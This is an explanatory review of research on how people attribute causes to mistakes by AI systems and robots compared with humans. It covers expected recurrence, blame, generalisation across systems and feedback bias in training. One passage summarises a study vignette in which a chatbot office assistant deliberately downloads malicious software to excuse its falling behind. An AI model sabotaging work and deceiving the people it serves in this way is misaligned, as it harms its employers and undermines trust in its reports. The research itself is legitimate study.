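# Attribution bias in human judgements of AI: effects on feedback, incident reports and trust

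## What does it mean to explain a mistake by a fixed defect?

In psychology, an attribution is a person's explanation of what caused an event or action. Research on attribution developed around people's judgements of other people, such as why a pupil failed an exam or why a politician changed sides. People now make similar judgements about AI systems. When a chatbot gets a date wrong or a program rejects a sound loan application, whoever notices forms some idea of why. That idea can affect whether they use the system again, how they rate its next answer and what they write down about the failure. Here, attribution bias means a systematic gap between the cause people infer and the cause the evidence supports. The worry is that people attribute an AI system's mistake to a permanent fault more readily than they would a person's, whether or not the evidence supports it.

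Suppose a benefits office sends a claimant with two part-time jobs a letter awarding £341 a month, when the correct figure is £412. The letter would look the same whether a clerk or an AI system worked out the figure from the file, and whatever caused the mistake. If it was a clerk, the claimant might think that the clerk has never understood the rule on second jobs, was rushing before lunch, or had a payslip too blurred to read. Each of these explanations has a rough counterpart for an AI system. It may get second jobs wrong every time. It may have made the mistake by chance, since many AI systems choose their words partly at random and can be right on one run and wrong on the next. Or it may have had the same blurred payslip.

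### Locus, stability and controllability

The terms for sorting these explanations go back to Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book founded the field. Heider split causes into "factors within the person and factors within the environment", a distinction psychologists now call locus. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, set out two further properties, stability and controllability. Stability is whether a cause will persist. Someone who rows across a lake can credit the lake's narrowness, which will not change, or the wind, which may drop. Controllability is whether the agent could have acted otherwise. A clerk's tiredness and slacking are both internal and temporary, but the clerk can control only the slacking.

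A fixed defect, in these terms, is a cause that lies inside the agent and lasts.

| Cause | Clerk | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, lasting | Has never understood the second-job rule | Gets second jobs wrong every time |
| Inside, passing | Was rushing before lunch | Had an unlucky random draw |
| Outside, lasting | The form has no box for a second employer | The same form |
| Outside, passing | One payslip scanned badly | The same payslip |

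A passing internal cause is harder to recognise in an AI than in a person. People know that a clerk can make a mistake by rushing, but fewer know that a language model's answer can vary from run to run. An observer who has ruled out the payslip as the cause may therefore conclude that the model "can't do second jobs" because they can't think of another explanation, even if they don't dislike machines.

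Weiner ties each property to a different reaction. Stability governs expectation, so people who put an outcome down to a lasting cause expect it again, while people who put it down to a temporary cause are less sure. Earlier theorists had credited locus with this effect. Weiner objected that they had compared skill with luck, and skill is both more internal and more stable than luck, so their results could not show which property mattered. Weiner also cites a study of faulty products, in which buyers who blamed a bad company expected more trouble and wanted their money back, while buyers who blamed a bad shipment were content to exchange the product for another. Weiner concedes that none of the individual studies is definitive and relies on their consistent agreement.

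Controllability governs anger and pity, so we get angry with people who fail through laziness but feel sorry for those who fail through inability. In a survey that Weiner describes, people recalled occasions when they had been angry; 59% of the episodes involved an act they considered voluntary and unjustified, and another 28% involved an avoidable accident. Locus governs pride and self-esteem, which matter least to someone judging a machine because they concern how the agent feels about its own performance. Weiner later called these links "definitively replicable" in a review of the field, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, though he was assessing his own theory.

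Weiner points out that the properties in this scheme belong to the cause as the observer sees it. An early version of the theory classed ability as stable, but ability is not stable for anyone who believes the person can learn, and some people treat laziness as a stable trait. Similarly, whether "gets second jobs wrong" counts as a lasting property of an AI system depends on whether the observer thinks somebody will notice and retrain it. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they see a cause as lasting, because they cannot infer this from the type of cause.

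In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley gave the standard method for choosing among the rows of the table. It uses three kinds of information, which the encyclopedia entry *Attribution Theory* lists as consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. The cause lies with the clerk if other clerks get this file right (low consensus), this clerk also gets other sorts of file wrong (low distinctiveness), and the clerk gets this file wrong again next week (high consistency). A claimant with only one letter has none of this information. How much of it an observer needs before calling an AI error a lasting defect is a separate question.

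### Correspondence bias and its critics

Kelley's second rule, the discounting principle, is for an observer who has seen only one event. It says that the observer should not attribute an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is present. If the payslip was illegible, the wrong figure reveals little about whoever read it. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, review the evidence that people who accept this rule in the abstract still break it in practice. They define correspondence bias as the tendency to infer a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. For instance, observers rate basketball players who shoot in a badly lit gym as worse players, even though the players were assigned to gyms by chance.

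The classic demonstration concerns opinions. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Some read a defence of Castro and some an attack. The exam question, printed with the essay, either let the writer pick a side or assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

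When the writer had a free choice, the average estimates were 59.62 for the student who defended Castro and 17.38 for the one who attacked him. When the exam question dictated the side, they were 44.10 and 22.87. The students made some allowance for the instruction, since the gap fell from about 42 points to about 21, but if they had allowed for it fully, there would have been no gap. Jones and Harris worried that some students had missed the instruction, but the same tendency appeared in two follow-up experiments. Estimates for the student ordered to defend Castro varied far more than in any other condition, with some readers taking the essay nearly at face value and others ignoring it almost completely.

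The effect has replicated better than much of the psychology of its period. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested 28 published findings, each in roughly half of 125 samples. The samples totalled 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the findings were statistically significant in the original direction, including one from an essay task in *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*.

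It is less settled whether the bias is an error. A student who detested Castro would probably have written a weaker defence of him, so a competent one should slightly raise a reader's estimate of the student's sympathy, even when the examiner demanded it. How much is hard to say without knowing how well people argue for things they don't believe. Gilbert and Malone use "error" to mean only a departure from a rational baseline, and they acknowledge critics who say that the experiments give people too little chance to answer correctly. They also argue that several processes produce the bias, which would explain why three decades of work had yielded no agreed account of it. Sometimes the observer doesn't know about the situation, because nobody mentioned the payslip, or knows about it but underestimates its force. Knowledge of the situation can also make the behaviour itself look more extreme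 than it was, and some observers start from a judgement of character and then correct it too little.

Textbooks long taught a related claim, that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's acts by character. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis, which pooled the published tests, found little support for it, and the average effect was zero after a correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results). The claim had rested for decades on a few much-cited studies, while many contrary ones went unread. However, it did hold for negative events, and the pattern reversed for positive ones. A mistake is a negative event, so Malle's result doesn't rule out the worry about AI errors, but the worry can't be derived from a general law that people excuse themselves and condemn others.

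Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, extended the assigned-position experiment to a robot. They showed 231 US adults a one-minute speech for or against legal medical marijuana, given by either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and told them whether the speaker had chosen the position or been assigned it. When the position was assigned, viewers rated the person's true attitude at 5.31 after a speech in favour and 4.00 after a speech against, on a seven-point scale where 7 means support. They rated the robot's at 5.63 and 2.48, a gap more than twice as wide. Viewers were also more confident about the robot's attitude than about the person's.

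That result may not show a stronger bias against machines, though it looks like one. A person can argue for something they don't believe, but a robot reciting a script has no private belief, so its words are perhaps the only thing its "attitude" could mean. Edwards and Edwards make this point, and suggest that people may reason about humans as social psychologists do and about robots as behaviourists do. The speeches were also not mistakes, so the experiment bears on wrong benefit letters only by analogy. It does show that locus can be hard to assign. If the office typed last year's rule into the AI system's instructions, reasonable people will disagree about whether the fault is in the system or in its circumstances. Stability is easier to judge, because one can ask whether the same file will come out wrong next month.

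### A lasting defect, blame and the decision to stop

After a mistake, observers tend to combine three judgements: that the defect will last, that the agent is to blame, and that they will stop using it. They can hold any one of these without the others.

A caseworker who finds that the AI system always mishandles second jobs may hold nothing against it and keep using it while sending the second-job files to a colleague. That caseworker believes the defect is lasting and has responded rather well. A supervisor who learns that a clerk rushed the file may be annoyed, because the clerk could have taken more care, but still expect no repeat and change nothing. A manager may think the wrong letter was a one-off and blame nobody, but still drop the system because one more such letter would cost more than the system saves.

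The judgements do influence one another. Weiner notes that people are angrier at laziness when they see it as a trait than when they see it as a lapse. But the judgements can also have opposite effects, as they did in an experiment on AI failure. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, had 541 US adults read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit that the reader lost, with either humans or an AI making the decision. Readers judged the human decisions fairer, by 2.72 to 2.28 on a five-point scale. They also thought that the AI had less control over the outcome, which on Weiner's account should have made them judge it less harshly. It did, but only by 0.03 of a point, with a confidence interval that starts at zero. Readers also thought that the AI had performed less consistently, and this lowered its fairness rating by 0.10. Together, the two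 beliefs account for a net 0.07 of the 0.44-point difference, leaving about 0.37 unexplained.

In a second experiment with 599 people, Jones-Jang and Park varied how likely success had seemed beforehand. Readers judged the AI's unfavourable decision more harshly than the human's when experts had put the chances of success at 97%, but judged the two about the same when the chances were 50%. Disappointed expectations can evidently lead people to judge harshly even if they have no settled view about defects, so a low fairness score is weak evidence of what cause they had in mind.

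### Where the judgements leave a record

These judgements matter outside psychology mainly because they leave traces in three places, and each trace preserves something different.

Reliance is how far a person follows or uses an adviser's output, as measured by their behaviour. A caseworker who first guesses £400, then sees the AI's £341 and settles on £390 has relied on it a little. Measuring reliance doesn't reveal people's reasons. A manager who drops the system because a rare error would have serious consequences shows the same reliance as one who drops it because they think it is permanently broken.

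Another is the scoring of outputs by raters, the people who judge an AI system's answers for training or evaluation. A rating is a score for a single answer, and a preference label records which of two or more answers is better. Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model that can already write produces two answers to the same question, and a rater labels the better one. After collecting many thousands of these labels, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer, using a formula that converts the raters' choices into a numerical score for any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

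The raters' choices therefore affect answers that no rater ever sees, and so would any consistent bias in those choices. But the label doesn't record why a rater rejected an answer. One rater may reject it because the figure is wrong and another because "these things can't do sums", and both give it the same label.

People who fill in incident reports, the structured records that organisations keep of failures and harms, are asked for a cause. These reports are the one place where the attribution is written down, and a later reader may take it for a finding. If the cause of the wrong letter is recorded as "AI error" when the real problem was the scanned payslip, the office will repair or replace the system and leave the scanner as it was.

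## Do people see AI mistakes as more lasting than human ones?

In the few experiments on this question, people thought a machine's failure was more likely to recur than a person's. The difference was modest, and nearly all the direct evidence comes from studies in which people read stories about humanoid robots. Participants who expected the robot to fail again also held it less responsible than a human employee, so the result doesn't seem to reflect simple hostility to machines.

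### Expecting the same failure again

In *Robots or frontline employees?*, Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020) asked 331 US adults to imagine checking in to a hotel on an important business trip. Either a human employee or Pepper, the same model of robot that gave the marijuana speeches, was behind the desk. In half of the stories, the check-in goes smoothly. In the other half, the employee or robot ignores the guest for half a minute, takes a long time to verify the booking and hands over a key card that doesn't open the door, and the room turns out to be occupied by another guest.

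Readers then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with two similar statements, one of which was "It is likely that a similar situation could occur again at this hotel". After a failure, the average rating was 6.21 for the robot and 5.68 for the employee. After a success, it was 6.38 for both.

The gap of 0.53 is a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). If you picked one reader of each failure story at random, the one who had read about the robot would give the higher rating about five times in eight, compared with four in eight by chance. Whether the story featured a person or a robot accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Both groups thought a repeat likely, since even the lower average, 5.68, is well above the midpoint of 4.

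The gap comes more from leniency towards the employee than from harshness towards the robot. Expected recurrence was only 0.17 lower after a robot's failure than after its success, but 0.70 lower after an employee's. People seem to have taken a good check-in as typical of the employee and a bad one as partly the result of a bad day, while they took either as typical of the robot. Belanche and colleagues had instead expected people to see a robot's failures as more lasting than its successes, because a failure would confirm their initial scepticism, and to rate employees about the same in both cases. They count their prediction as confirmed because the gap between robot and employee was wider after a failure. But the employee's ratings changed more than the robot's, so the reasoning behind the prediction did not hold up.

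Both statements are also about the hotel and don't mention the robot or the employee. A guest who returns next month will probably meet the same robot, or another running the same software, but may well find a different person on shift. Someone who thought the two equally incompetent could therefore still give the robot the higher rating. The double booking might also come from the hotel's reservation system, which neither the robot nor the employee controls. The half point measures how much more likely people think another bad check-in is, and we don't know how much of it reflects a belief that the robot is defective.

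Belanche and colleagues repeated the comparison with 229 other Americans, this time using only stories of failed service at a restaurant. The waiter is slow to respond, suggests a German Riesling to a customer who asked about Italian wines, forgets the customer's burger and mixes up the friends' meals. Expected recurrence was 6.09 for a robot waiter and 5.43 for a human one, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The result held up and was, if anything, slightly larger. The statements were the same except that "restaurant" replaced "hotel", so they still leave unclear whose failure will recur.

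This second experiment also tested whether people would be more optimistic about a robot that learns. In the robot groups, participants read that the restaurant's manager had told a local newspaper the next day either that the robot followed fixed scripts or that it used sophisticated AI to learn and adapt over time. Participants noticed the difference, rating the sophistication of the scripted robot at 1.61 out of 5 and the learning robot at 3.88. But expected recurrence was 6.25 for the scripted robot and 5.94 for the learning one, and this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The learning robot still scored about half a point above the human waiter.

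The comparison with the waiter isn't quite even, because readers of the human story got no newspaper article. They had to rely on their own ideas about whether waiters improve, and apparently they assumed that waiters do. Some of the pessimism about the scripted robot was also sensible, since people who hear that a machine repeats fixed scripts have good reason to expect the same behaviour again. A high rating for that robot is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. The learning robot's ratings are better evidence, because readers had been given a reason to expect change and mostly set it aside.

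### Traits, attitudes and burnt cakes

If people attribute a machine's failure to a lasting fault inside it, they should also be more likely to attribute its other behaviour to its traits. The evidence on this is mixed.

In their experiment with speeches on medical marijuana, Edwards and Edwards found a difference between robot and person only for speeches against legalisation, an unpopular position given that about nine in ten Americans support legal medical use. For these speeches, chosen and assigned combined, viewers rated the robot's true attitude at 2.56 and the person's at 3.89, on a scale where low numbers mean opposition. For speeches in favour of legalisation, the ratings were 5.78 and 5.52, which is no real difference.

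Viewers hardly believed the person, even one who had freely chosen the unpopular position. They rated that person's attitude at 3.81, close to neutral, and rated a robot that had chosen the same position at 2.62. A likely reason is that viewers know what most people think about medical marijuana and used that knowledge when judging a person, whereas nobody knows what most robots think. If so, the pattern resembles the one at the hotel desk, with people taking the robot's behaviour at face value but adjusting their view of the human based on what they know about humans.

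An unpopular speech is not an error, though, and Edwards and Edwards didn't ask whether the speaker would do the same again.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, included real mishaps and found little difference between human and robot. They gave 90 Swedish-speaking university students pictures of "Ellis" in a kitchen. For 47 of the students Ellis was a person, and for 43 a humanoid robot. In the eight pictures Ellis did such things as mop the floor, make a fantastic cake, burn a cake and break a glass. The students rated how plausible each of seven causes was for each behaviour, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state and a disposition. By the researchers' count, the ratings for human and robot were similar in 46 of 58 cases. (Seven causes and eight behaviours make 56 cases, so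 the count is slightly off, but the proportion hardly changes.)

On average, people rated a disposition as a less plausible cause of the robot's behaviour than of the person's for all eight behaviours, though the difference was statistically significant for only five. For burning the cake, the average ratings were 2.5 for the robot and 3.4 for the person, and for breaking the glass they were 2.6 and 3.6. These two differences go against the idea that people are quick to see fixed defects in machines.

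There are good reasons not to give these results too much weight. The researchers note that the Swedish word they used for "disposition" also means "personality trait", and a student who would say that a robot has a faulty gripper might not say that it has a clumsy personality. The seven causes also didn't include a fault in design or programming, the explanation that matters most here. With only about 45 people in each group, a difference the size of the one at the hotel would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time, so "similar" in 46 cases means that the researchers didn't detect a difference. And with that many separate tests, about three of the twelve differences they did detect could be due to chance.

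Thellman and colleagues' ratings for goals may help reconcile their results with those of the hotel experiment. The students thought it unlikely that Ellis burned the cake on purpose, but they rated this as more likely when Ellis was a robot (2.3) than when Ellis was a person (1.4). In a doctoral dissertation on social robots, Zerka (2023) similarly reports that when it was unclear whether a behaviour was accidental, people were at least as inclined to read it as intentional in a robot as in a human. Zerka takes this as a sign that people think of the robot as "a deliberate, programmed machine". Someone who thinks of a robot this way can expect a mishap to recur because the program that caused it is still in place, without believing that the robot has a bad character, or any character at all. This explanation would account for high ratings of recurrence alongside low ratings of disposition,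 but nobody has tested it directly.

### More lasting but less to blame

Belanche and colleagues also asked readers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the failure was due to the agent (the robot or employee) and how much it was due to the firm. Readers rated the two separately, so they could blame both.

| After a failure | Employee | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel: expected to recur (1–7) | 5.68 | 6.21 |
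| Hotel: due to the agent (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| Hotel: due to the firm (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.42 |
| Restaurant: expected to recur (1–7) | 5.43 | 6.09 |
| Restaurant: due to the agent (1–5) | 4.30 | 3.95 |
| Restaurant: due to the firm (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.92 |

Participants thought the robot's failure was more likely to recur than the human's, but they held the robot less responsible for it. At the hotel, the difference in responsibility was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, larger than the difference in expected recurrence. Some of the responsibility seems to have shifted to the business that bought and installed the robot, but this shift was smaller and, in the restaurant, not statistically significant.

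In Weiner's theory, people expect a failure to happen again if they think its cause is stable, and they get angry if they think the cause was controllable. They can therefore expect a machine to keep failing without being angry at it. For example, most people who lose a coin to a jammed vending machine are sure that it will take the next one too, but few blame the machine.

However, the responsibility ratings are closer to a measure of locus (where the cause lay) than of blame, because each scale ran from the agent or firm at one end to "other causes" at the other. Belanche and colleagues combine locus and controllability into one concept, responsibility, on the grounds that the two usually go together, but this may not hold for a machine. A reader could think that the cause was entirely in the robot's software and still hold the hotel responsible for installing the robot. If some readers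 rated responsibility on that basis, the low score of 3.09 understates how many of them thought that the robot was defective.

Other experiments suggest that people see machines as having less control over their behaviour. Across the eight kitchen scenes, the students in Thellman and colleagues' study rated the person's behaviour as more controllable than the robot's (4.61 versus 4.08). The difference was especially large when Ellis lied about having cooked dinner. For the four negative behaviours combined, however, the difference was not statistically significant.

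Horstmann and Krämer (2022), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that people held a robot only slightly responsible for its comments, even when told that it chose them itself. In the study, 394 people took a quiz with the robot Pepper through recorded videos that they believed were live. The questions were deliberately hard ("How big are sand grains?"), and after every second answer Pepper gave either warm praise or harsh criticism, such as "I am impressed by how bad you are at this". Beforehand, some participants read that Pepper decided freely what to say, and others read that a programmer had fixed its comments in advance. The first group held Pepper more responsible for the comments, but their ratings still averaged only 1.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.48 in the second group.

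Participants, however, rated the robot as less sociable after criticism than after praise, with averages of 2.27 and 3.88 out of 5 on word pairs such as "cold" and "warm". Explaining that a programmer had written the criticism did not detectably reduce this difference. Horstmann and Krämer conclude that the participants committed the fundamental attribution error, an older and broader term for correspondence bias. It is at least as plausible that participants were describing the robot's behaviour without judging its cause, since reading out insults is cold behaviour whoever wrote them. The experiment included no human quizmaster for comparison and no question about recurrence, so it can't show whether people are harder on robots or expect their faults to last.

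Edwards and Edwards found that when a robot gave an unpopular speech, viewers attributed the opinion to it just as firmly if someone had assigned the speech as if the robot had chosen it. Their overall impression of the robot was better, however, when the speech was assigned (4.71 against 3.91 on a seven-point scale). For a human speaker, the assignment made no significant difference to the impression. In Horstmann and Krämer's experiment, by contrast, an excuse for the robot's behaviour changed whom people held responsible but did not improve their opinion of the robot. A general impression of a machine is evidently a poor guide to what someone thinks caused its behaviour.

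People sometimes judge an AI more harshly than a human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a scenario in which a human user and an AI system both contributed to a bad outcome. They rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2), more blameworthy (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). But the user and the AI had different roles, whereas the person and the robot in the hotel experiment did the same job and made the same mistake. An AI system can attract more blame than its user but less than an employee who did what the AI did. Participants in the 2026 study tended to explain their ratings by the norm the AI had broken and by what they assumed about its intentions and foresight. This fits Weiner's theory, and it suggests that people are lenient towards machines only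 while they think a machine couldn't have known better.

### From humanoid robots to language models

The robots in these experiments differ from current AI systems in ways that could change the result. Most participants had little experience with robots. Of Horstmann and Krämer's 394 participants, 112 had never had contact with a real robot, and the rest reported little contact. Belanche and colleagues acknowledge that their stories gave the two robots more ability than the real ones had at the time. Participants with so little experience have to reason from a general idea of what robots are like. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen it get similar questions right and wrong, and Kelley thought observers need this kind of information about consistency. That person may have a much better idea of which mistakes last, or may just have different preconceptions.

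The conversational fluency of language models can also affect whether people look for the cause of a mistake at all. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues argue that people expect humans to slip up, so a minor error by a humanlike conversational agent (such as a chatbot) seems normal. In two experiments, users who perceived an agent as more humanlike were less inclined to look for the cause of its error, and their satisfaction fell less. If this applies to today's chatbots, people will let many small mistakes pass without forming a view about whether the fault is permanent. The hotel experiment can't show this, because the researchers asked every reader about causes and recurrence, including any who wouldn't otherwise have wondered about them.

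The effect may also depend on the type of mistake. *When AI Fails* (2026) compares travel advice from generative AI with advice from human agents in two experiments. Customers generally reacted more strongly to the human agents' failures than to the AI's, both in their loyalty and in what they would tell others about the company. The exception was hallucinations, where the AI makes up information, which customers took particularly badly. The experiments measured intentions towards the company, so they don't show whether customers expected the mistakes to happen again. But the results are a reason not to treat "AI errors" as a single category. A tired employee might also reply late, but people don't ordinarily invent hotels, so an observer can't explain that mistake by imagining how a person would have come to make it.

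The closest recent evidence on lasting faults is *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its four experiments, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. One would expect the same beliefs to lie behind the high recurrence ratings for Pepper, and here people held them about AI systems more generally. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) is consistent with this. People who thought of an AI as a partner reacted badly when it failed them, and drawing their attention to its ability to learn reduced the damage. Neither study measured stability, but together they make it likely that the robot finding holds in direction for current AI. Its size, half a standard deviation, is much less certain to hold. The finding of lower responsibility is less certain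 still, since people may credit a fluent language model with more foresight than they would a robot receptionist.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people expect the same error to recur more when a language model makes it than when a person does. To improve on the questions about the hotel, researchers would have to ask about the model separately from the company that uses it. They would also have to distinguish two kinds of recurrence, which hardly mattered for a scripted robot. A language model may repeat a mistake occasionally, by chance, or it may make it every time until its developer releases a new version. A participant who says that the mistake "will happen again" could mean either, but only the second is a belief in a lasting defect.

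## Does one AI failure count against other AI systems and tasks?

A defect in one AI system is weak evidence about another, which may come from a different company and run on different software. But there is fairly good evidence that people who read about an AI system's failure expect more trouble from a second AI system than readers of the same story about a person expect from a second person. It is much less clear that people who see an AI fail at one task doubt it at other tasks more than they would doubt a person.

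### From Arkansas to Kentucky

Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, was getting 56 hours of home care a week under a state disability programme. In 2016 an algorithm used by the state cut her hours to 32 without explanation. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, based an experiment on press coverage of the case. They gave 205 US adults a short article about it. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person if they had read about a person, would get disability benefits wrong while working for the state of Kentucky.

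This was the first of 13 studies, which had 3,724 participants in total. All 13 were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. Two more of the studies used the same design with other news stories and kinds of participants.

| Failure in the article | Second agent | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
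| Disability care, Arkansas | Kentucky | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Welfare payments, UK | Arkansas | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud checks, Michigan | Reader's own state | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

The gap is consistent but modest. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about six times in ten. The technology workers generalised as much as everyone else.

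None of the three studies included a group that read about no failure, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the article and how much was there already. The ratings would look the same if Americans already thought algorithms were worse than people at working out benefits. In later studies, Longoni and colleagues told readers that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average, so that everyone would start from the same figure. The gap remained, but that figure covers both algorithms and people, so a reader could still suppose that algorithms make most of the errors.

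The article also affected whether people said they would apply for benefits. In one study, 201 people who were pregnant or had children under 18 read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most family assistance payments wrong. They then imagined needing the money in their own state, where the same kind of agent (algorithm or person) did the calculations. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, the algorithm group averaged 3.97 and the person group 2.93. The expectation of another error statistically accounted for about 30% of that gap, and for about a quarter of a smaller gap in a study of disability benefits, so people apparently had other reasons to avoid an office that uses an algorithm.

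### Why the second system falls under suspicion

Longoni and colleagues explain their results by a long-standing finding in psychology that people see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. If people see algorithms as much the same, they will apply what they learn about one to the others. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as they did. The average rating was 5.34 out of 7 for humans and 1.86 for algorithms. This gap is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that group loyalties make algorithms seem alike. People may see algorithms as alike because they are manufactured, as they do with other manufactured things.

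Another possible explanation is attribution. People may blame a clerk's failure on a bad day, which gives no reason to expect other clerks to fail, but blame an algorithm's failure on a lasting internal cause that other algorithms could share. Longoni and colleagues compared the two explanations in their second study. They told 502 people that an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most unemployment benefits wrong, and asked about the counterpart in Arkansas. Participants then rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work are to one another, and whether the causes of the errors were internal or external to the agent.

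Both ratings differed between the two groups. Participants rated the algorithms as more alike than the people (5.60 against 4.46, a gap of nearly one standard deviation). They also rated the cause as more internal for the algorithm (4.17) than for the person (5.10), on a scale where lower means more internal. But only the difference in perceived similarity helped to explain why they generalised more from the algorithm. The Arkansas algorithm scored 0.67 points higher than the Arkansas person for likely errors. In a statistical model containing both ratings, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 points of this difference, and locus (how internal the cause was) for almost none (−0.01).

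This result is only weak evidence against attribution, because the locus scale was a poor test of it. Participants rated why the agent had carried out the task, not why it got the task wrong. Of the four items, one contrasted intrinsic with extrinsic motivation and another contrasted doing the task for its own sake with doing it for some external reason. A clerk calculates benefits because the state pays a salary, and this alone could explain the clerk's fairly external score of 5.10, whatever participants thought had caused the mistakes. The algorithm's average of 4.17 is close to the midpoint, and individual ratings varied much more than they did for the clerk. I'd expect this pattern if many participants had no idea what would count as an algorithm's motivation.

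The study also didn't measure stability, the property Weiner ties to expectation. Weiner would therefore predict a null result for locus, even with a well-worded scale. The order of the questions is another problem, because participants rated similarity just after predicting how the second agent would do. Some may have called algorithms alike to fit that prediction.

The third study avoids the problem of order by changing what people believed about similarity. Half of its 403 participants read an extra note saying that different states use different contractors, so the algorithms "share very few similarities". Without the note, readers rated the second algorithm at 5.28 and the second person at 4.39. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. A matching note about people did not affect the ratings of the person.

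This result also partly supplies the missing baseline. If readers had simply thought that algorithms handle benefits badly, learning that the states use different contractors should not have closed most of the gap. However, the note came close to stating that Michigan's failure had no bearing on Arkansas, so the result shows that people generalise less when they are given a strong reason not to.

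This doesn't count against attribution either. To expect a failure in Arkansas, a reader must believe both that a permanent fault in Michigan's software caused the first failure and that Arkansas has similar software. The note removed the second belief. To test the first, researchers would have to vary whether Michigan's failure had a lasting cause, for example by telling some readers that a corrupted data file had caused it.

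Two further studies complicate the claim that this generalising is separate from a dislike of algorithms. In one, with 400 participants, people who felt uneasy about new technology generalised more from the algorithm. Those who scored below 3.17 out of 5 for unease did not reliably generalise more from the algorithm than from a person. In the other, readers expected fewer errors from a second algorithm if a person would make the final decision (4.30, against 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone). Longoni and colleagues reason that a human in the loop stops people from seeing the system as an outsider. A simpler explanation is that readers expected the person to catch some of the mistakes.

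Participants in the second study took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and there was no detectable difference in how much high and low scorers generalised. But a participant could score well without knowing whether two states buy from the same supplier.

Dai and colleagues attribute the same asymmetry to the belief that AI can't learn from its errors. That belief alone explains why people would expect the *same* system to fail again. It explains why they would expect a different system to fail only if they think that no AI can learn, which is itself a belief that AI systems are alike. The two explanations may therefore describe one line of thought, in which this system has a fault, it won't learn to correct it, and the others are built the same way. Longoni and colleagues' note about contractors closed most of the gap without mentioning learning, so perceived similarity seems to be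 the link between systems. An experimenter could test this by describing two AI systems that can't learn and come from unrelated developers. If people still generalised from one to the other, similarity of design would matter less than Longoni and colleagues think.

### When the AI misbehaves on purpose

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked whether one assistant's misconduct counts against others in the same way as incompetence does. Some participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Others read a neutral version in which the assistant downloaded ordinary software and kept working. The neutral version provides a baseline, which Longoni and colleagues' studies lack.

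In the first experiment, 720 people rated the assistant and then assistants of that kind in general, on questions such as how likely each was to do something illegal against orders and how much moral concern each deserved. The sabotage lowered opinions of both chatbot and human assistants as groups, and the two effects did not differ significantly.

The asymmetry appeared only in the second experiment, which had 684 participants. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and the story described it simply as an AI or a human. The groups were also much wider: "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ezal's sabotage counted against the whole group only when Ezal was an AI.

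Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, as Longoni and colleagues had found. But the choice of groups may be enough to explain the result. "Humans, in general" includes everyone a person has ever met, so one saboteur can hardly change their view of the group. Most people know far fewer AIs. The second experiment also introduced the name and the wider groups together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

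The first experiment is the fairer comparison because it compares like with like on occupation, and it found no double standard. It involved sabotage, whereas the benefits studies involved a calculation error, and people may generalise about character differently from competence. Still, the result leaves open the possibility that some of the gap in the benefits studies existed before participants read about a failure.

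In the first experiment, participants judged the unnamed chatbot more harshly than the human assistant. In the second, participants judged the AI Ezal itself less harshly than the human Ezal, even though the AI's misconduct did more damage to its group's reputation. The hotel check-in produced a similar split between how much responsibility people assigned and how likely they thought the failure was to happen again.

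### From one task to another

When an AI system fails at one task, observers also have to judge how well it will do others. A person who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do algebra, but may be able to add without knowing any algebra. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it can mislead them. They call this habit human projection.

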